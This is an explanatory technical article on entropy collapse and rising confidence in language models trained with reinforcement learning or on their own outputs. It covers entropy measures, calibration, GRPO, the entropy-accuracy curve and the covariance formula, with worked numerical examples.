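# Entropy collapse and rising confidence in language models trained on their own outputs

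## Entropy, confidence and the training loops that change them

In entropy collapse, the randomness of a language model's output falls to near zero while the model trains on text it produced itself. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the context. The model first learns these probabilities from text that people wrote. In much of the later training, the model answers a set of prompts, a scoring rule or a filter sorts the answers, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make the favoured answers more probable. This training therefore changes the distribution that its own data come from.

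After enough rounds of this loop, the distribution often narrows, so the model gives fewer different answers to the same prompt and assigns each a higher probability. This often reflects successful learning, since a model that has learned its times tables should put nearly all its probability on 56 when the prompt is 7 × 8. But a model can also put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, such as 54, and the two cases are hard to tell apart without an answer key. Reading about this problem can be confusing because "entropy" and "confidence" each have several meanings in the literature.

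### Four entropies

Token entropy is the uncertainty of the distribution over the next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v given the prompt and everything written so far, then

token entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over the vocabulary.

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero when one token is certain to be chosen, and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the choice is between two equally likely tokens.

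Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, and policy entropy is token entropy averaged over the responses the model samples for a set of prompts. Papers compute this average differently. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages within each response and then across prompts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages over all the tokens in a group of responses at once, so longer responses count more. If a model writes one response of 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 nats and another of 900 tokens with a mean of 0.1 nats, the first method gives 0.30 nats and the second gives 0.14. Policy entropy also depends on the prompts, which change with each training batch. Researchers get a cleaner reading by measuring the model after every round or checkpoint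 on a probe set, which is a fixed set of prompts not used in training.

Whole-response entropy treats each complete response y as one outcome:

whole-response entropy = −Σ P(y) ln P(y), summed over all possible responses.

Listing every possible response is infeasible, but whole-response entropy can be estimated from samples because, by the chain rule of probability, it equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a sampled response. It therefore tends to grow with length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the common correction of dividing by length amounts to assuming that a long response carries no more uncertainty than a short one. That assumption is roughly true for some tasks but plainly false for others.

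Answer entropy is the uncertainty over final answers once equivalent answers count as one. If c is a group of responses that give the same answer and P(c) is the total probability of that group, then

answer entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues call the free-text version semantic entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings but 0.33 nats over the two meanings, which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. To group answers by meaning, they use a second, smaller model to check whether two answers follow from each other, and merge them only if both do. For math problems with numerical answers, a program can usually just compare the numbers.

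P(c) has to be estimated from samples. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled sequences in each group. It is simpler to count the samples in each group, which requires no access to token probabilities. If six of eight samples agree, P(c) is 6/8. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls the counting version cluster-assignment entropy. Counting is coarse, though, because an answer with a true probability of 0.05 fails to appear in eight samples about two times in three. An answer entropy of zero measured from eight samples is therefore weak evidence that the true entropy is zero.

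Token entropy can be well above zero even when answer entropy is zero. Suppose a model answers 7 × 8 in exactly four tokens. The first is "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Then", each with probability 1/4. The second is "it" or "this", each with probability 1/2. The third is "is", "equals", "makes" or "gives", each with probability 1/4, and the last is always "56". The token entropies are 1.39, 0.69, 1.39 and 0 nats, an average of 0.87. There are 32 equally likely responses, so whole-response entropy is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Answer entropy is zero because all 32 responses end in 56.

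Policy entropy can also be low when answer entropy is high. Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution in which one token is equally likely to be a plus or a minus sign, and every other token is certain given the tokens before it. Policy entropy, averaged over the tokens, is 0.69 divided by 200, or about 0.003 nats, which looks like total collapse on a training chart. But the two signs lead to different answers, so answer entropy is as high as it can be with two answers.

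None of the four quantities depends on whether the answer is right. If the answer in the first example were 54 instead of 56, every number would stay the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore claim to detect only confabulations, the subset of errors that are also arbitrary. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) pairs answer entropy with the average log-probability of the tokens, because a consistently wrong model might still give its own output low probability. That could help in some cases, but in the four-token example the token probabilities are low only because of the wording, and they would be just as low for 54.

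### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Implied confidence is confidence that a researcher infers from the model's probabilities or samples. It can be measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, or as the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. Stated confidence is what the model outputs when prompted for its confidence, either in words ("fairly sure") or as a number ("90%"). A stated number is a string of generated tokens, and it need not match the implied confidence. For example, a model can output "60%" next to an answer that it gives in all 50 samples.

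Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. In a perfectly calibrated model, of all the answers given with confidence 0.8, exactly 80% are right. The usual summary of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting n predictions into bins by confidence:

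ECE = Σ (number of predictions in the bin / n) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

Discrimination, a different property, is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

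Ten invented answers show how far the two can diverge.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Mean confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.4. With bins 0.2 wide, all ten answers fall in the top bin and ECE is 0.545, so the model is badly calibrated. But the four right answers and six wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of them, so AUROC is 0.96. A user who kept only the answers at 0.95 or above would keep five, four of them right. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.4 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

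Temperature scaling is the standard fix for poor calibration. It divides every logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) by a single number T, the temperature. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and raises its entropy, and a T below 1 sharpens it. Guo and colleagues choose T on a separate set of examples with known answers, by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows as the probability of the right answer falls. Scaling keeps the options in the same order, so the top answer and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the top answer.

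If a confidence is a single probability of being right, the same operation divides its log-odds by T. With T = 5, the ten confidences above fall to between 0.61 and 0.71, and ECE drops from 0.545 to about 0.25. AUROC stays at 0.96 because the confidences keep the same order. Temperature scaling can therefore make a model less sure of its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration of a language model's next token from calibration of its answer to a question, and a temperature that fixes one may not fix the other. In practice, software applies the temperature separately at every token. They show with a two-token toy model that raising it can then lower the entropy of the whole response. This happens when the higher temperature moves probability towards a first token whose continuation is nearly fixed. For a single token, entropy always rises with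 temperature unless all the options are already equally likely. Two entropy readings are therefore comparable only if the sampling temperature was the same for both.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, a checker scores each response by comparing it with a known solution or by running a unit test or some other program. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step of GRPO goes as follows.

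The model first samples a group of G complete responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt. The checker gives each rollout a reward R, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, a measure of how much better it did than the group:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a muddled step in a solution that still reaches the right number gets full credit.

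Finally the optimiser updates the weights, using the clipped objective from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced the PPO algorithm. Let r be the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the model sampled it. The optimiser maximises the average over tokens of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range and ε is a small number, often 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases beyond 0.12, and if its advantage is negative it stops rewarding further decreases below 0.08. The minimum is there so that clipping applies only when a change would improve the objective. If an update has pushed the token's probability the wrong way, the full correction stays in force. None of this is a hard limit on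 r. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, clipping removes the incentive to go further, and updates made for the sake of other tokens can still carry a probability past the boundary.

Language-model trainers had used PPO with a second large model that estimated the expected reward. GRPO replaces that model's estimate with the group's mean reward. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). Hao and colleagues leave the penalty out, as do Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*.

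The model learns from a group of rollouts only if their rewards differ. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the exact update for rewards of 0 and 1, setting aside clipping and the penalty. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update points from the average wrong rollout towards the average correct one, and its strength is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k)) / G. For a group of eight, that is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none or all are. If each rollout is correct with probability p, the update is zero with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

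### One self-training round, and where the checker drops out

In a round of self-training, the model generates responses to a set of prompts, a filter discards some of them, and ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the rest. The next round starts from the fine-tuned model. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version called rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the filter keeps the correct responses. It puts this method and GRPO in a common scheme, where every method multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a coefficient. In rejection sampling the coefficient is 1 for a kept response and 0 for a discarded one. In GRPO it can also be negative, so training directly lowers the probability of wrong responses, whereas self-training lowers it only by raising the probability of the kept ones.

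In both loops, outside information enters only through the checker or the filter. An intrinsic reward replaces these with a score based on the model's own certainty or on agreement among the samples, and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. Suppose eight rollouts for 7 × 8 give 54 five times and 56 three times. With a checker, each 56 gets an advantage of +1.29 and each 54 gets −0.77. A reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority reverses the signs, so each 54 gets +0.77 and each 56 gets −1.29. In a self-training round, a correctness filter selects the three right answers for fine-tuning, and a majority filter selects the five wrong ones. With no filter, fine-tuning uses all eight answers and reproduces the model's existing mixture, apart from sampling noise.

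### Three ways for entropy to fall

To describe what the narrowing does to performance, researchers report two scores. For avg@k they sample k responses per prompt and take the share that is correct. Its expected value is simply the success rate p, whatever k is. For pass@k they ask whether at least one of the k responses is correct, which for one prompt has probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If c of n samples are correct, the standard unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Both scores are then averages over prompts. Guessing alone can produce a high pass@k when there are few possible answers. For example, random guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of 0.90.

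The table below uses invented figures for one prompt with two valid methods, algebra and geometry, and one tempting wrong answer. It shows a model before training and three states that training might leave it in. "Route entropy" is the entropy over the three outcomes in the first columns.

| State | Right, by algebra | Right, by geometry | Wrong | Route entropy | Answer entropy | avg@8 | pass@8 |
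|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| Learned the answer | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Lost a solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| Locked in on the error | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.077 |

Learning and lock-in have exactly the same answer entropy, so on this one prompt, without the answer key, you can't tell them apart by sampling and counting answers, however many you sample. The term sharpening covers both. It means moving probability towards outputs that already have a lot of it, which is good or bad depending on whether those outputs were right.

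Losing the geometric solution does not change answer entropy, avg@8 or pass@8 on this prompt, but it hurts performance on problems that only geometry can solve. A model that solves each of two such problems half the time scores 0.5 on avg@8 and 0.996 on pass@8. A model that always solves the first and never the second also scores 0.5 on avg@8, but its pass@8 is 0.5. A fall in pass@k while avg@k holds steady or rises is therefore the usual sign of lost diversity, though detecting it requires a set of prompts with known answers.

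Lock-in is the state in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so that training on its own samples can no longer correct it. How firm it is depends on the training loop. In the last row of the table, p is 0.01, and by Bay and Yearick's formula about 92% of groups of eight are unanimous and produce no update. Training with a checker can still correct the model slowly, because a lone correct rollout among seven wrong ones gets an advantage of +2.65. At p = 0.0001, fewer than one group in a thousand contains such a rollout, so correction is practically impossible. With a majority reward, the lone correct rollout gets −2.65, so the prompt's own samples can only strengthen the lock-in. Any correction then has to come from elsewhere, for instance from updates on other prompts that happen to shift the same weights.

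## How far entropy falls in reinforcement learning, and what the fall predicts

Policy entropy usually falls fastest at the very start of reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues measured the fall in 11 base models, which had been trained only to predict text. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath) and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They were trained on maths and coding problems with a verifiable reward, using eight sampled responses per prompt and dropping prompts where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. The training included no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which can hold entropy up.

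Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training produced about 7% of the gain in accuracy.

Entropy falls further in some training runs than in others. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths, entropy fell from 0.37 nats to 0.018 with four weight updates per batch of rollouts, and to 0.118 with one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

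### A curve from entropy to accuracy

Within each run, accuracy rose as entropy fell, and Cui and colleagues found that a curve with only two coefficients fits the relation closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on the validation problems and H is policy entropy on the training prompts. The term exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. At H = 0.6 it is 1.82, and at H = 0, when every token is certain, it is 1. Under the fit, accuracy falls by a for each extra effective option. The slope of the curve is −a exp(H), so a is also the rate at which a model converts its last remaining entropy into accuracy. On its own b means little, but b − a is the accuracy at zero entropy. Since entropy can't go below zero, b − a is a ceiling for as long as the curve holds.

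Suppose a run scores 24.5% when entropy is 0.6 nats and 36.3% when it is 0.3. (These readings are invented.) Then

a = (0.363 − 0.245) / (1.822 − 1.350) = 0.25, and b = 0.363 + 0.25 × 1.350 = 0.70.

The ceiling is 0.70 − 0.25, or 45%.

| Policy entropy (nats) | exp(H) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.822 | 24.5% (measured) |
| 0.3 | 1.350 | 36.3% (measured) |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 42.4% (predicted) |
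| 0 | 1 | 45.0% (predicted ceiling) |

Accuracy rose 11.8 points as entropy fell by the first 0.3 nats, and it will rise only 2.6 more over the last 0.1. The exponential curve matters a little, because a straight line through the same two readings would put the ceiling at 48.1%.

Cui and colleagues tested how well the curve predicts the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models. They fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps, then predicted accuracy over the next 200. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, was 0.9% for maths and 1.2% for coding. For the final step alone, it was 0.5% for maths and 1.9% for coding.

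These errors are small, but they make the forecast look more impressive than it is. The formula has no time variable, so predicting accuracy at step 150 requires the entropy at step 150. Without later entropy measurements, the formula can predict only the accuracy ceiling. If these models followed the average pattern, more than three quarters of the improvement had also already happened by step 36, 15% of the way through the run, and most of what remained to predict was a plateau.

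The coefficients a and b changed with the training data but stayed the same when Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms that compute advantages differently. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues therefore treat a and b as properties of the model and its data, and suggest that fits on small models could predict the final accuracy of larger ones. The formula also fitted instruct models, which have already been trained to follow instructions.

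Cui and colleagues don't claim that the curve is universal. Other groups had already seen different entropy patterns with other starting models, or with training data that the model had not generated itself. Cui and colleagues also attribute the performance ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself, so a run with more entropy might go higher. Later work has sometimes repeated the relation without these cautions. For example, *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites it as a predictable link between entropy and performance.

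### Accuracy can rise while entropy stays up

Jin and colleagues tested directly whether a model has to give up entropy to gain accuracy. They added a term to the objective that pushes entropy up whenever it drops below 0.3657 nats, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Entropy dropped sharply, climbed back and then fluctuated around that threshold, ending at 0.31 nats. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, averaged over 64 attempts per problem. Without the term, accuracy rose quickly and then flattened, reaching 31.4% with entropy at 0.018 nats.

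The formula predicts accuracy poorly here. Fitting it to the start and end of the run without the term gives a = 0.51 and b = 0.83. At an entropy of 0.31, it then predicts an accuracy of 14%, but the run with the term scored 34%. The comparison is rough, since the curve is fitted to two points, and Jin and colleagues report entropy at the last training step but accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025. Still, neither problem is likely to explain a 20-point gap.

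Holding entropy up raised the average score on five maths benchmarks only slightly, from 45.0% to 45.4%. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark outside the training domain, it nearly halved the score, from 12.4% to 6.3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy, but it gives little support to the claim that keeping entropy high makes a model more accurate.

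Cui and colleagues' own interventions support this. They report that once they intervened, they saw no relationship between entropy and performance. An entropy bonus kept entropy stable at only one strength, and that setting did no better than the others. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy. One of their new methods, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level where it flattened out in ordinary training. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B from 45.8% to 52.2%, although the original curve predicted a lower score at higher entropy.

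Jin and colleagues also compared many finished models they had trained with different algorithms and settings. The table gives the Spearman correlation between entropy and score, which depends only on how the models rank on each measure. A positive value means models with higher entropy tended to score better. If all the runs lay on one curve of the kind Cui and colleagues fitted, every value for avg@64 would be −1.

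| Benchmark | Qwen, avg@64 | Qwen, pass@64 | Llama, avg@64 | Llama, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.83 | 0.46 |

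For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy is almost uncorrelated with avg@64 on four of the five maths benchmarks. The strong correlations are on tasks outside the training data, and they have opposite signs (−0.89 on LiveCodeBench and +0.63 on IF-Eval). One possible reason for the coding result is that Jin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a model with high entropy picks unlikely tokens more often, and one wrong token can break a program. The correlation with pass@64 is much weaker, which fits that explanation because pass@64 requires only one working program in 64.

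On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the IF-Eval correlation flips to −0.83. But it is based on only six trained models, and a Spearman correlation with that few points must reach a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The Llama columns are therefore better read as a failure to reproduce the Qwen pattern than as evidence of a different one.

Jin and colleagues also tried prompt entropy, the model's uncertainty over the tokens of the question, but it predicted accuracy no better. Across individual maths problems, its average correlation with the share of correct responses was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.21 for Llama.

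### Why the curve need not survive an intervention

In an ordinary run, the same updates change both entropy and accuracy. Each update raises the probability of responses that scored well, which improves accuracy. Many of those responses were already probable, so the update also concentrates the distribution, which lowers entropy. Because entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training, a smooth curve will connect them whether or not one causes the other. A term that acts on entropy directly changes it through a different mechanism, so coefficients fitted to ordinary runs give no information about how accuracy will respond.

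Policy entropy also mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording, as in the earlier 7 × 8 example. An entropy term can therefore keep average entropy high by spreading probability over different phrasings while the answers become steadily more reliable.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their analysis, whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on the sampled response's advantage and probability, not directly on performance. A trainer can therefore raise accuracy while holding entropy steady by choosing which responses to learn from. Their entropy-controlled runs kept improving for up to four times as long as the baseline before levelling off. They agree with Cui and colleagues that uncontrolled collapse makes training stall early,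 but they reject the idea of a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy.

### Larger runs and other tasks

The fall in entropy has held up better than the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a training recipe called ScaleRL and reports runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Entropy on a held-out validation set fell overall in every experiment, across different model sizes, response lengths and mixtures of tasks.

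They also compared a batch size of 768 with one of 2,048. Entropy was nearly the same at each step in both runs, but the larger batch did much better on downstream benchmarks at every stage. In their separate fits of validation accuracy against compute, the predicted ceiling was 0.610 for the standard recipe and 0.645 for the larger batch. This result is harder to reconcile with the entropy curve than Jin and colleagues' experiment, because nobody intervened on entropy here. If the same entropy can occur with different accuracies, a and b must depend on the batch size as well as on the model and its data.

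*PaperGuide* (2026), which covers an agent that reads scientific papers over several turns, also rejects the link between entropy and performance for its task, but on weaker evidence. The entropy of the agent's drafts fell, while the entropy of its solutions stayed high and its accuracy barely improved. These results could still fit the curve if solution entropy is what matters for accuracy, since both changed little.

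### Entropy and pass@k

Text tends to be less varied when entropy is lower. Across four of Jin and colleagues' training settings, the correlation between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the responses averaged 0.88. Pass@k can test whether that variety helps to solve problems.

The table below shows averages over the five maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues, leaves a few tokens out of each update to slow the fall in entropy.

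| Training | Final entropy | avg@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four updates, entropy held near its start | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Four updates, no learning from above-average responses | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

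Increasing the updates per batch from one to four cut the final entropy by a factor of more than six. It also raised avg@64 by less than a point and lowered pass@64 by three points, a mild version of the usual sign of lost diversity. Keeping entropy up recovered most of the drop in pass@64. But the run with by far the highest entropy did not have the highest pass@64, so more entropy is not always better, even by this measure.

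Training can raise a model's average score while lowering its pass@64 below that of the untrained model. On MATH500, ordinary training with four updates raised avg@64 from 43.8% to 72.1% but lowered pass@64 from 95.6% to 90.8%, so the trained model failed all 64 attempts on 24 more of the 500 problems. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 70.4%. Holding policy entropy on maths prompts near its starting value did not prevent this loss, since that run scored 69.8%.

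Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is again an exception to the pattern. With four updates per batch, it ended at lower entropy than with one (0.038 against 0.136 nats) and had a higher pass@64 on maths (57.4% against 53.7%) but a lower avg@64 (21.4% against 26.0%).

Much larger losses can occur when a model enters reinforcement learning with too little entropy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. The checkpoints had similar pass@64 scores before reinforcement learning, between 0.897 and 0.932, but their performance diverged during reinforcement learning with GRPO. For the checkpoint trained for 5.8 passes through the fine-tuning data, pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, and pass@1 fell from 0.085 to 0.020. By step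 400, its pass@10 had recovered only to 0.331.

According to the paper, this checkpoint generated nearly identical responses within each group of eight, so the rewards no longer differed and learning stalled. The evidence on entropy is thin because it comes from a probe set of only five prompts and tracks the worst token rather than the average. But entropy and accuracy fell together here, whereas Cui and colleagues describe accuracy rising as entropy falls. The pass@64 scores had also not predicted the failure, because even a model that rarely finds a solution will usually find it at least once in 64 attempts.

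Two other 2026 papers report better pass@k with methods that control entropy. Li and colleagues raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 to 50% above their baseline. In *PAEC* (2026), entropy fell steadily to a very low level under GRPO, while the paper's own method held it at a moderate level, had a steadier pass@16 than GRPO, and roughly matched Clip-Cov. Both groups were testing their own methods, and each method changes which tokens or responses the model learns from, so the gains can't be credited to higher entropy alone.

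## Why a policy-gradient step lowers entropy

A verifiable reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so the objective doesn't directly reward low entropy. Entropy changes as a side effect of making rewarded tokens more probable. The distribution becomes more concentrated if a rewarded token was already the most probable, and spreads out if it was rare. Cui and colleagues express this as a formula, adapting a proof by Liu from the same year.

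### The covariance formula

Suppose that in each context every token v has its own logit z(v), which training can change without touching any other. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

Suppose a training step changes each logit by a small amount d(v), and let m = Σ p(v) d(v) be the average change. To first order, ln p(v) changes by d(v) − m, so p(v) changes by p(v) × (d(v) − m). A token gains probability only if d(v) is greater than m.

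Entropy is H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), so it changes both through the probabilities and through their logarithms. The logarithms contribute −Σ p(v) (d(v) − m), which is zero by the definition of m. That leaves

change in H ≈ −Σ p(v) (d(v) − m) ln p(v) = −Cov(ln p, d).

Cov is the covariance, with each token weighted by its probability. When the logits that rise most tend to belong to tokens that were already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

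The logit changes depend on the algorithm. The plain policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. That effect is p(v) A(v), where A(v) is the advantage, here the token's reward minus the average reward. With step size η,

change in H ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p × A).

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far it moves the distribution, not by how far it moves the logits. This cancels the factor p(v), so the logit change is simply η A(v) and

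change in H ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A).

The missing factor matters most for rare tokens. The plain gradient barely moves a rare token's logit, however good the token is, because the model seldom samples it. The natural gradient moves that logit as much as it moves the logit of a common token with the same advantage. Language-model trainers rarely use the natural gradient because it takes a lot of computation. Cui and colleagues still base their own methods on its formula because, they argue, PPO also limits how far the distribution moves.

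### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a prompt with "red", "green" or "blue", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.802 nats. If only "red" earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The average of ln p is −H, so the natural-gradient covariance is the sum of p × (ln p + H) × A:

0.7 × 0.445 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.808) × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−1.501) × (−0.7) = 0.31.

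With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.031 nats. The step raises the logit of "red" by 0.03 and lowers the other two by 0.07. The new probabilities are 0.721, 0.186 and 0.093, and the new entropy is 0.770 nats, so the exact fall is 0.032 nats.

If only "blue" earns the reward, the covariance is −0.15 and entropy should rise by 0.015 nats. The exact update raises entropy from 0.802 to 0.817 nats. The table gives the predicted change per unit of step size for each possible reward.

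| Only rewarded answer | Probability | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | −0.312 | −0.099 |
| Green | 0.2 | +0.162 | +0.066 |
| Blue | 0.1 | +0.150 | +0.032 |

The natural and plain gradients change entropy in the same direction here, but they don't always. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and only the second is rewarded, the natural gradient lowers entropy slightly (−0.011), while the plain gradient raises it slightly (+0.017).

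Rewarding a rare answer such as "blue" raises entropy only until the answer becomes common. When the "blue" update is repeated in natural-gradient steps of size 0.1, entropy peaks at about 0.99 nats after 17 steps. By step 30, "blue" has a probability of 0.69, and entropy is down to 0.78 nats and still falling.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

That last example shows one reason to expect a positive covariance in a long training run. Responses that training keeps rewarding become probable, and rewarding them further concentrates the distribution. The other reason is that models are often right when they are confident, even before reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues interpret the high covariance at the start of training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated at that point, so it can safely build on the responses it already prefers.

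The covariance also shrinks as the distribution narrows. If "red" had a probability of 0.99 and the other answers 0.005 each, rewarding it would give a natural-gradient covariance of only 0.05, a sixth of the value at a probability of 0.7. This fits the measured runs, where entropy falls steeply at first and then levels off.

Easy prompts should have a higher covariance than hard ones, because on an easy prompt the probable responses are mostly correct. On a hard prompt the most probable response is often wrong, so high probability does not reliably coincide with high advantage. Cui and colleagues sorted training prompts into three groups by accuracy and found this ordering.

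The formula depends on the advantage but not on whether the answer is correct, so entropy falls just as readily when a faulty reward favours a probable wrong answer. The majority reward described earlier by definition rewards the most common answer, so the natural-gradient covariance over final answers cannot be negative.

Cui and colleagues compared the formula with real training by running GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, with one update per batch and without PPO's clipped objective. They treated each whole response as one action. For every prompt, they computed the covariance across the group of responses, with the log-probability divided by response length, and then averaged over the batch. They plotted this average against the measured change in entropy from one step to the next. The covariance started large, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive, while entropy fell quickly at first and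 then more slowly.

The paper calls the two curves highly similar, and its abstract says they "matched exactly". But it gives no correlation coefficient, and any two quantities that start high and level off will look alike on a chart. The covariance also describes whole responses, whereas the entropy is an average over tokens. The experiment shows that the covariance has the right sign and general shape, but it is a weak test of whether the formula can predict individual steps.

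### Which tokens push entropy down

Within a training batch, different tokens' effects on entropy mostly cancel. Cui and colleagues computed a covariance term for every token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. The average over all tokens was only 0.003, but the top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, and their terms add up to roughly 40% of the net total.

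Later papers work out the effect of each sampled token separately. Hao and colleagues distinguish four cases, based on the token's advantage and how probable it was.

| | Probable token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

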